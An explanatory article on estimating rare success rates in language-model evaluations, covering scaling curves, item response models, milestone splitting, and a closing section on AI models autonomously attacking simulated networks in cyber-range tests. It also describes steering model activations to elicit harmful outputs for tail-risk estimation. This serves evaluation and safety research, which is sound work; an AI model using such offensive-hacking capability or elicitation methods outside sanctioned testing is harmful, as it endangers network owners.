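An average of log probabilities can rank models differently from their accuracy. Suppose model A has a success probability of 0.01% on every item, while model B has 1% on a tenth of the items and 0.001% on the rest. B's accuracy is 0.10%, ten times A's, but its average base-10 log probability is −4.7, against −4 for A, so B looks worse. When accuracy is near zero, it depends mostly on the few items that are easiest for the model, while the average log probability depends on all of them. If each item has only one right answer and it is a short text, averaging the probabilities instead of their logs avoids the problem.

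A long solution can be written in many ways, so a model may give the reference text a low probability because it would have worded the solution differently. The opposite error is also possible, because a solution can be almost identical to the reference and still be wrong. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin et al., 2026) points out that two code changes can receive similar probabilities even when a single character decides whether the software tests pass. On multiple-choice items, the probability of the right option also doesn't reflect how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong ones.

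The measure failed when Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked their two sets of weak models by the probability each model gave to the reference solutions. The τ was 0.33 on AIME, about what two plain rollouts per problem achieve, and −0.05 on HLE. These models came from several families and had different post-training, so differences in style may well have outweighed differences in ability. Comparisons within one family, trained with one recipe, should be more reliable.

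Forecasting accuracy from a probability score requires a second curve, which is hard to fit when successes are rare. On the Delphi models, van Adrichem and colleagues first fitted bits per byte against compute, then accuracy against bits per byte. When they used only the small models, all the accuracies available for the second curve were near zero, so the forecasts stayed near zero and missed by 16 to 24 points. Adding eleven stronger outside models fixed the second curve, but a developer training the world's strongest model would have no such models to add. Small errors in the predicted bits per byte also still became large errors in accuracy, because accuracy rises so steeply at this stage.

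An evaluator can check whether a probability score predicts accuracy by plotting one against the other for models of the same family that succeed often enough for their accuracy to be measured. If models with similar probability scores have very different accuracies, the score can't replace the original test.

### Noise that more items do not remove

*Signal and Noise* also examined whether longer tests are better. The researchers drew random subsets of existing tests and recalculated the ratio of signal to noise. All the tests improved up to about 1,000 items, but some gained little after that. AutoBencher, a set of more than 30,000 questions written by a language model, improved little beyond about 2,000. A subset of 300 ARC-Easy questions had less noise than all of AutoBencher.

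This doesn't contradict the square-root rule for the standard error, because "noise" here means variation between checkpoints of the same model. All the checkpoints answer the same questions, so the error from sampling those questions largely cancels when their scores are compared. On a long test, the remaining variation is real change in the model between checkpoints. On ARC-Challenge, the scores of billion-parameter models ranged over 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints. A longer test would measure each score more precisely but would not bring the scores closer together.

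Averaging the last few checkpoints reduces this variation without new items or training runs. On the 30-test average, it raised the share of dataset pairs that small and large models ranked in the same order from 68.9% to 71.3%. Averaging the small models' checkpoints before fitting reduced the forecast error for bits per byte on GSM8K from 7.5% to 3.9%, but it improved forecasts on only 20 of the 30 tests.

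Dropping questions can help as well. Rankings of training datasets were more consistent across model sizes on the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios than on the whole exam. Faulty questions may be part of the reason, since 10 of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of questions had errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. These results concern comparisons of training datasets, most of them on tests where small models have some measurable skill. They are a good reason to measure how much scores vary between checkpoints before adding questions to a test, but they don't show that 1,000 items are enough to detect a success probability of 0.01%.

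### Placing models and items on one scale

Item response models, which come from educational testing, use a model's results on easy items to infer its chances on hard ones. They give each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty z, measured on the same scale. In a common version, the probability of a right answer is

p = σ( d × (θ − z) )

The constant d describes how sharply an item separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it.

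If d is 1 for every item, a model with θ = 0 solves half the items at z = 0, 12% at z = 2 and 0.09% at z = 7. A hundred items at z = 0 would measure its ability with a standard error of 0.2, enough to estimate the success rate at z = 7 to within about 20%. Counting successes at z = 7 would take about 27,000 items to reach the same precision. But the estimate from easier items depends heavily on the assumed curve. If d for the hard items is 1.5 instead of 1, the success rate at z = 7 is 0.003%, about 33 times lower.

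*Item Response Scaling Laws* combines this model with answer probabilities. In a simulation, probabilities from just two models were enough to recover the difficulties of 100 items almost perfectly. With right-or-wrong marks, comparable accuracy required at least 64 models. The researchers then analyzed results from 6,612 checkpoints, with up to a billion parameters, on ten multiple-choice tests. They estimated item difficulties from models trained on 5 of 25 datasets. For models trained on the other 20, they needed only 50 items per test to estimate ability, which rose linearly with the logarithm of compute.

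On seven of the ten tests, this method ranked the training datasets at least as well as traditional scaling laws. On BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, it found no useful trend. The researchers explain that the questions on these tests are almost equally difficult and do a poor job of distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones.

In the same paper, the researchers also split each test into an easy and a hard half, estimated ability from the easy half, and used it to predict scores on the hard half. The predictions were close, and abilities estimated on ARC-Easy also predicted scores on ARC-Challenge. An evaluator with a flat accuracy curve can run the same check on the hardest items that the models sometimes solve. If scores on easy items don't predict scores on those, they are unlikely to predict scores on items that no model solves.

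Even if the check succeeds, the method has a gap near zero accuracy, because an item's difficulty has to be estimated from models that sometimes solve it. The method therefore suits established tests better than new ones that no model can solve. In a smaller experiment with repeated sampling, the researchers removed questions with extremely low success rates, the kind that make a curve flat, because these could not separate the models.

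### Splitting a long task into milestones

Evaluators can also avoid counting rare successes by dividing a task with several stages into milestones, starting the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each one, and multiplying the success rates. If four milestones each have a success rate of 10%, the agent completes the whole task once in 10,000 attempts. Estimating that rate to within 20% takes about 250,000 runs of the whole task, but only about 900 runs of each milestone, or 3,600 shorter runs in total.

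The saving is just as large when every run fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a published test in which two Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. Forty failures at the complete task would put the chance of success below 8.8%, with 97.5% confidence. Forty failures spread evenly over four independent milestones put it below 0.088⁴, or 0.006%.

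The difference comes entirely from the assumption that milestone outcomes are independent, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example of how it can fail. Suppose a hidden condition, such as whether the agent has understood the task, holds in 10% of attempts and decides the outcome of every milestone. Each milestone then has a 10% success rate when tested separately. Multiplying the rates for four milestones gives 0.01%, but the agent completes the whole task in 10% of attempts. If any such dependence is possible, forty milestone failures only show that the chance of completing the task is below about 9%, so they are no more informative than forty failures at the whole task.

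Starting the agent from a state that an evaluator has set up can also make the estimate too high, because that state may be tidier than one the agent would reach by itself. The estimate can be too low if the agent finds a route that skips a milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Højmark and colleagues that milestone estimates can understate success on the full task.

Starting each stage from states that the agent itself reached removes part of the problem. The chance of passing two milestones is the chance of passing the first times the chance of passing the second after passing the first, whether or not the two are independent. The later runs must keep everything the agent carried over, including its notes and mistakes. This method works only while the agent passes the earlier milestones often enough to supply starting states. An evaluator can check prepared states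 by using a stronger agent that sometimes completes the task, and comparing the product of its stage success rates with its measured success rate on the whole task.

Many real tasks also allow more than one attempt, and the risk depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. For the same forty failures, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts at single milestones an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. The limit is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

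Yu and colleagues use a single prepared state to compare base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions and use tools. Such models score near zero on SWE-bench Verified because they can't operate the software around them. Yu and colleagues replayed successful runs by strong agents and ran the tests after every code change to find the step at which the tests first passed. They gave each base model everything before that step and let it try to finish the task. Ranking ten base models by the share of tasks they finished within 16 tries gave almost the same order as ranking their fully trained versions by SWE-bench Verified score, with a rank correlation of 0.988.

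The probability of the recorded step also worked well, with a correlation of 0.964 on runs from another test, or 0.915 when the researchers averaged over all the steps of a run instead. HumanEval, a test of writing short stand-alone functions, had a correlation of −0.394. These figures are uncertain because they come from only ten models. With that few, an observed correlation of 0.90 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.6 to 0.98. The method also gives the base model all the earlier work, so it predicts a ranking after further training but doesn't estimate how often the base model could complete a task alone.

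### Making rare outputs common and correcting for it

Safety researchers face the same counting problem with harmful outputs that a model produces once in thousands of answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations so that it produces harmful outputs more often, then sample from the altered model. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain output, that output counts as only a thousandth of a success. In symbols, the estimate from K samples is

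(1/K) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of output x under the original and altered models. On average, the estimate equals the original model's true rate.

The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of about one in 10,000. The comparison is weak at that rate, though, because the researchers checked their results against 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt, which would contain only one harmful output on average.

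The method assumes that the altered model can produce every harmful output that the original can. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing in some of the original model's probabilities or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens. Still, an output that is possible but very rare under the altered model will usually be missing from the sample, which usually makes the estimate too low. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a related failure in methods that search for inputs leading to a chosen output. For the rarest outputs, these methods often find no such input and give an estimate of zero.

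Using importance sampling to measure weak abilities would be harder. The altered model has to be better at the task, and making a model more willing to answer doesn't improve its multiplication. A teacher's logits could supply the missing skill, and the importance weights would then correct for the help. But over a long solution, the weight p(x)/q(x) is a product of hundreds of token ratios and can vary enormously, so a few samples may dominate the estimate. An evaluator would need to check the results against plain counts on items that the model solves perhaps 1% of the time.

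The result also applies only to the exact prompt tested. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording could change the probability of a harmful output by several orders of magnitude, so even a precise estimate for one item is of little use for predicting the result on another.

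## When more items change the shape of the curve

Adding test items makes the original score more precise, whereas hints, answer probabilities and milestones replace it with a different measurement. If the new items come from the same population as the old ones, each model's expected accuracy equals its success probability, whether the test has 100 items or 10,000. The extra items reduce the scatter around the expected curve. A longer test can therefore change how a plotted curve looks only where scatter, or the step size near zero, had hidden the true shape.

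### Flat at 100 items, different at 10,000

Suppose four models of increasing size take a free-answer test of 100 items. The three smaller models score zero and the largest scores 40%. The true accuracy of the smaller models may rise with size but be too low for 100 items to detect, or it may be zero for all three.

| Model | True accuracy if rare but rising | Expected successes in 100 items | Expected successes in 10,000 items | True accuracy if it jumps | Expected successes in 10,000 items |
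|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.01% | 0.01 | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| Second | 0.1% | 0.1 | 10 | 0% | 0 |
| Third | 1% | 1 | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Largest | 40% | 40 | 4,000 | 40% | 4,000 |

If accuracy is rising, 10,000 items will almost certainly produce successes for the second and third models, and the smallest has a 63% chance of at least one. The flat line then becomes a slope on a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis, the curve still turns up sharply at the largest model, as in the arithmetic example, but the extra items show that the ability was growing well before it became useful.

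If accuracy really jumps, the three small models still score zero when the test grows from 100 to 10,000 items, and the upper bound on each one's success probability falls from 2.95% to 0.03%. This makes the jump clearer, because the largest model's 40% accuracy is about 14 times the third model's upper bound with 100 items and about 1,300 times with 10,000.

When every model is at the floor, including the largest, more items only lower the upper bounds on accuracy. Lower bounds can still be useful. For example, a developer who has to show that a model succeeds less than once in 1,000 tries needs about 3,000 tries with no successes. On a multiple-choice test, more items bring the curve closer to the chance level instead of zero.

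### When the new items are easier or harder

The expected curve moves if the new items differ in difficulty from the old ones, for example if an evaluator adds 300 easier items to a test of 100.

| Model | Accuracy on the 100 old items | Accuracy on the 300 new items | Accuracy on all 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Medium | 1% | 40% | 30% |
| Large | 30% | 90% | 75% |

The old test shows a jump at the large model, while the longer one shows a steady rise, even though the models and their ability on the old items are the same. Adding harder items instead would make the whole curve look nearly flat. If the three models got 0%, 0% and 2% of the new items right, the large model would score 9% on all 400.

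Small changes in how people produce items can cause this. An expert who has used up their best ideas for hard questions may write easier ones. A program that draws numbers from 0 to 99 instead of 10 to 99 will include some multiplications by zero.

To check that the items match, an evaluator can score the same models separately on the old and new items. This works best with models in the middle of the scale, since a model near zero will score near zero on both sets. In the example, the large model's scores of 30% and 90% make the mismatch obvious. Smaller mismatches are harder to detect: with 100 old items and 300 new ones, the accuracy of a model at around 50% must differ by about 16 points between the two sets for an 80% chance of detection. Testing more models on the same items helps less than one might expect, because they all answer the same random sample of questions.

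Two sets can also match for strong models and differ for weak ones. A weak model may owe all its successes to a few very easy items, and the new set may have none of them. It is therefore worth comparing whatever else is known about the items, such as the length of the answers or the number of steps in a solution. Where the items fall into types, the evaluator can keep the old mix by weighting:

accuracy = Σ wₜ × aₜ

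Here wₜ is the share of type t in the old test, and aₜ is the accuracy on all items of that type, old and new. Suppose half of an old test is three-digit sums and half is four-digit sums, and a model gets 20% of the three-digit sums and 2% of the four-digit sums right. Its expected score is 11%. On a new test with nine three-digit sums for every four-digit sum, its expected score would be 18.2%, but weighting the two types equally brings it back to 11%.

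Anyone still planning a test can avoid the problem by writing one large pool of items, shuffling it and using the first few hundred. If more are needed later, the rest of the pool is a random sample of the same population.

### Jumps that survived better measurement

Some jumps remain after researchers replace right-or-wrong marks with continuous scores. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave an early example in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, tested them about every 43 billion training tokens, and plotted their scores on twelve tests against training loss instead of model size. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start. On MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and GSM8K in English and Chinese, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

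For the two exams, the researchers also tracked the probability of the correct option, which showed the same threshold. The Brier score started to improve earlier, but this is weak evidence of learning, because a confidently wrong model can improve its Brier score by spreading its probability evenly over the four options. Learning the answer format is unlikely to fully explain the threshold, since scores on RACE, a reading exam with a similar format, rose from the start.

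These results are now mainly of historical interest. On a test as long as MMLU, a flat line at 25% leaves little room for hidden improvement. But on GSM8K, where guesses are almost never right, accuracy can increase several-fold and still look close to zero on a plot. The Delphi models later improved steadily on GSM8K with hints, at training budgets where their scores without hints looked flat, so the threshold may only mark the point at which accuracy becomes visible. The figure of 2.2 is also specific to one mix of training text and one tokenizer.

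Zhao and colleagues found a different kind of jump by training the same network many times. At each size, they trained 200 small networks to add numbers and 250 to do a counting task, changing only the random seed. The addition networks were trained on sums of up to 35 digits, written in reverse order with position markers to make them easier, and tested on sums of 40 digits. At many sizes, their accuracy on the longer sums fell into two clusters, one high and one low.

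A curve with one seed per size jumps when it passes from the low cluster to the high one. On the counting task, some seeds gave a sudden jump and others an almost straight line, with the same training data and settings. Although single-seed curves can jump, the share of addition networks that scored above 20% mostly grew gradually with size. The exception was the first appearance of the high cluster, which was abrupt even across hundreds of seeds. Networks with two layers did not produce this cluster, and at three layers it was already well separated from the low one.

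Exact match might have created the clusters, because it gives no credit for a nearly correct sum. To check this, the researchers took the largest loss on any single token of each answer, which measures how close the network came to getting every token right. The networks still fell into two clusters by this measure.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost far too much, so for MMLU they started with two already trained models from the Qwen2.5 family. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the models further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

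| Share of MMLU questions in the mixture | Accuracy of the 80 copies with 0.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Above 20% | All around 25% or more |

With 10% MMLU questions, every copy of the model with 1.5 billion parameters scored around chance or better. The split among the smaller copies also appeared in their loss on the answers, and a single-peaked distribution would produce such a split less than 0.1% of the time, according to a statistical test. Sampling error can't explain the split, because a score near 25% on the full 14,042 questions has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points.

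However, the copies near 0% failed because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. The jump from 0% to 25% is real, but it reflects the ability to pick a letter and is little evidence of knowledge of law or virology. When a model scores below chance, it is worth reading a few dozen of its answers before adding more test items. It is also uncertain whether resetting the top of a finished model produces as much variation as training a new one from scratch.

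The split was larger in a grammar experiment, in which 80 networks per set-up learned to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules, a correct one based on sentence structure and a simpler one based on word order. On test sentences where the rules disagree, a network that follows the correct rule scores 100% and one that follows word order scores 0%. Networks with three layers scored around 70%. Most of those with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%, and a million more test sentences would not change those scores.

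### How often scores follow a smooth law

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at how common smooth growth is. They re-examined 46 tests from an earlier scaling study and found that scores formed a straight line against a simple transformation of the models' loss, such as its exponential, on 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, went up and down, scattered widely, showed no trend, or followed an S-shaped curve, which the researchers call "breakthrough" scaling. An S-curve can be perfectly smooth, but its early part gives little warning of the rise.

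More items would probably fix some of these 28 tests. Lourie and colleagues sorted them by the shape of the plotted scores and did not separate sampling error from real irregularity, so it is unclear how many of the noisy ones are too short. But they also compared ten tests that two research groups had both used, and the problems there often had causes other than too few items. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one group's models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, while the other group's models covered a wider range of losses and did show one. CommonsenseQA gave a clean trend in one group's results and an up-and-down curve in the other's. The groups had used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. On a third test, one group's software had contained wrong answer keys.

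The 39% comes from one collection of models and tests, and a curve can fail to be a straight line for many reasons, so the figure is not an estimate of how often abilities emerge suddenly. But it does mean that an evaluator shouldn't assume a smooth law for a new test just because other tests follow one. Krajewski and colleagues had much better results with their twelve benchmarks, but they first removed the scores close to chance, where measurements are most erratic.

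### Testing a smooth law against a jump

The evaluator should write down the smooth law before running any new items. It could be the formula from the arithmetic experiment, fitted to models with plenty of successes and extended down to those whose accuracy looks flat. If the evaluator chooses the law after seeing the new scores, they can nearly always find a smooth curve that passes through them.

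A model's expected number of successes is the success probability the law predicts for it times the number of items. For the two weakest of the five models in the arithmetic example, the law predicts accuracies of 0.032% and 1.0%, which give 0.1 and 3 expected successes on 300 items. The model at 1.0% has a 95% chance of at least one success, so a zero would be good evidence against the forecast. The model at 0.032% would score zero 91% of the time even if the law were exactly right. Testing that forecast takes about 9,400 items. If the evaluator can't run that many, the plan should state that the test covers only models with a predicted accuracy of 1.0% or higher.

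Stronger models need far fewer items, so giving all of them 9,400 would waste most of the money. AISI has released an open-source tool called optstop, which continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimates are precise or stable enough. When accuracy is near zero, a stopping rule like this must use the binomial upper bound, because a rule based on the usual standard error would stop the test after a few failures in a row.

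If small models get some items right, and they couldn't have guessed or memorised the answers, then they have some ability. This doesn't prove that the ability grows smoothly, because all models below some threshold could share the same low success rate. A test of the smooth law therefore has to compare it with a jump law that gives those models one common rate.

To compare the two, the evaluator calculates how probable the observed scores are under each. For a model with k successes in n items, the logarithm of this probability is, apart from a constant,

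k × ln p + (n − k) × ln(1 − p)

where p is the success probability that the law assigns to the model. The evaluator adds up these values over all the models. In the table, the smooth law predicts 0.032% and 1.0% for the two weak models, while the jump law gives both the single rate that fits their scores best.

| Items per model | Typical numbers of successes | How many times as probable under the smooth law |
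|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 and 1 | 2 |
| 300 | 0 and 3 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 0 and 10 | 760 |
| 10,000 | 3 and 102 | more than 10²⁵ |

A factor of seven is weak evidence here, because if the two models were equally good, all three successes would still come from the same one a quarter of the time. With about 800 items, the model at 1.0% has an 80% chance of at least six successes, and six successes against none is significant on the exact McNemar test.

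Even 102 successes against 3 show only that these two models have different success rates. Accuracy could still jump between them, or further up the curve. The smooth law becomes more credible with each additional model whose score it predicts correctly. A jump law has an unfair advantage if the analyst picks the threshold, the rate below it and the rate above it after seeing the scores, because three free constants can fit five points quite well. A fairer test is to fit both laws without one of the models and see which predicts its score better. If neither predicts it well, growth may be gradual but faster than the smooth law allows, as in the accelerated emergence that Hu and colleagues measured.

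### When to buy seeds or model sizes instead

More items won't help if we don't know what happens between two model sizes. The two strongest models in the arithmetic example score 33% and 77%. The smooth law predicts about 51% for a model whose chance of getting a token right lies halfway between theirs. If the ability jumps, that model should score about 33% or about 77%. A test of 100 items has a standard error of 5 points at this level, which is small enough to tell these results apart.

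The new model might still score at one of the two levels by chance, depending on its random seed. Suppose that 10% of seeds learn a skill at one model size, 50% at the second and 90% at the third, and that a developer trains one model at each size. The curve then has an 81% chance of showing a single clean jump, equally likely at the second size or the third, and a 10% chance of showing a drop. The steady increase from 10% to 90% in the share of seeds that learn the skill appears only if the developer trains many models at each size.

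The arithmetic for seeds is the same as for items. If three seeds all fail, up to 63% of seeds might still succeed at that size. If one seed in five learns the skill, it takes 14 training runs for a 95% chance of at least one success. Developers can't repeat training that many times with their largest models, but they can with smaller ones. Mixed results at the smaller sizes would be a sign that a single large run may go either way.

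Accuracy can also vary between seeds without forming clusters. If the standard deviation between seeds is 5 points and the test has 1,000 items, a single run with accuracy around 50% estimates the typical accuracy at that model size with a standard error of 5.2 points. Using ten times as many items reduces this error to 5.0 points, while adding three more seeds reduces it to about 3.

### A cyber test that went from none to all

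AISI's December 2026 result looks like a pure jump. On Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that an infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, but does not give the number of Sol's attempts.

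The runs are enough to show that the models differ on this network. If Sol had made only two attempts and were as able as GPT-6.2 Astra, both failures in the 14 runs would be Sol's only one time in 91. The runs are less informative about each model's success rate. Using one-sided 95% bounds, the rate is at least 76% for GPT-6 Astra and at least 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra, while Sol's could be as high as 45% after five failures and 22% after twelve.

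The ability itself may not have appeared suddenly, because a long task can turn a moderate improvement into a result like this. If an attack has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the attack in 1.2% of runs, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it in 82%. The weaker model would have an 87% chance of failing all twelve runs. It would need about 260 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success, which would cost $0.8 million to $1.3 million at the price per run that van Adrichem and colleagues give. Real agents can retry steps or find another route, so this example only illustrates how little zero successes rule out.

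An earlier AISI network had 32 planned steps, so evaluators could measure partial progress. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached between 11 and 22 steps, averaging 15.6. Claude Mythos Preview later completed all 32 in 3 of 10 runs, which puts its success rate between 11% and 60%. A plot of completed attacks would show zero for Opus 4.6, although it typically got about halfway. AISI deliberately planted no route in Zero Energy, so evaluators had no predefined steps to count.

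For the models that succeeded, time and cost are finer measures than success rate. The two Astra models have indistinguishable success rates, but Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Sol has no solution time to compare.

Tests with many items give a less extreme picture of the step from Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, gave both models its FrontierCyber challenges, which involve attacks on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* lists these success rates:

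| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench (long attacks) | 27% | 59% |

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges and solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios at least once. Sol had plenty of measurable hacking skill, then, while it was scoring zero on Zero Energy. That makes it unlikely that the ability appeared without earlier progress, but AISI could not have predicted from these results that the next model would succeed every time. Results from two models also can't show that growth between them was smooth, and a rise from 14% to 63% is a large step. On the elite challenges, two models score zero, and there is again no way to tell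 which is closer to a success.

Sol's result of zero also depends on how AISI ran the test. The institute notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended, and no security team was defending the network.

Repeating the same test on Sol hundreds of times would be a poor use of money. AISI could learn more by raising Sol's token budget in stages, or by starting it from positions that the Astra models reached and seeing how often it finishes. AISI already plans something similar for the next version of the range, which will test models separately from outside the network and from a foothold inside it. To predict how the models do against other networks, AISI needs more test items in the strict sense, meaning new ranges, and this one took five months to design, build and secure.
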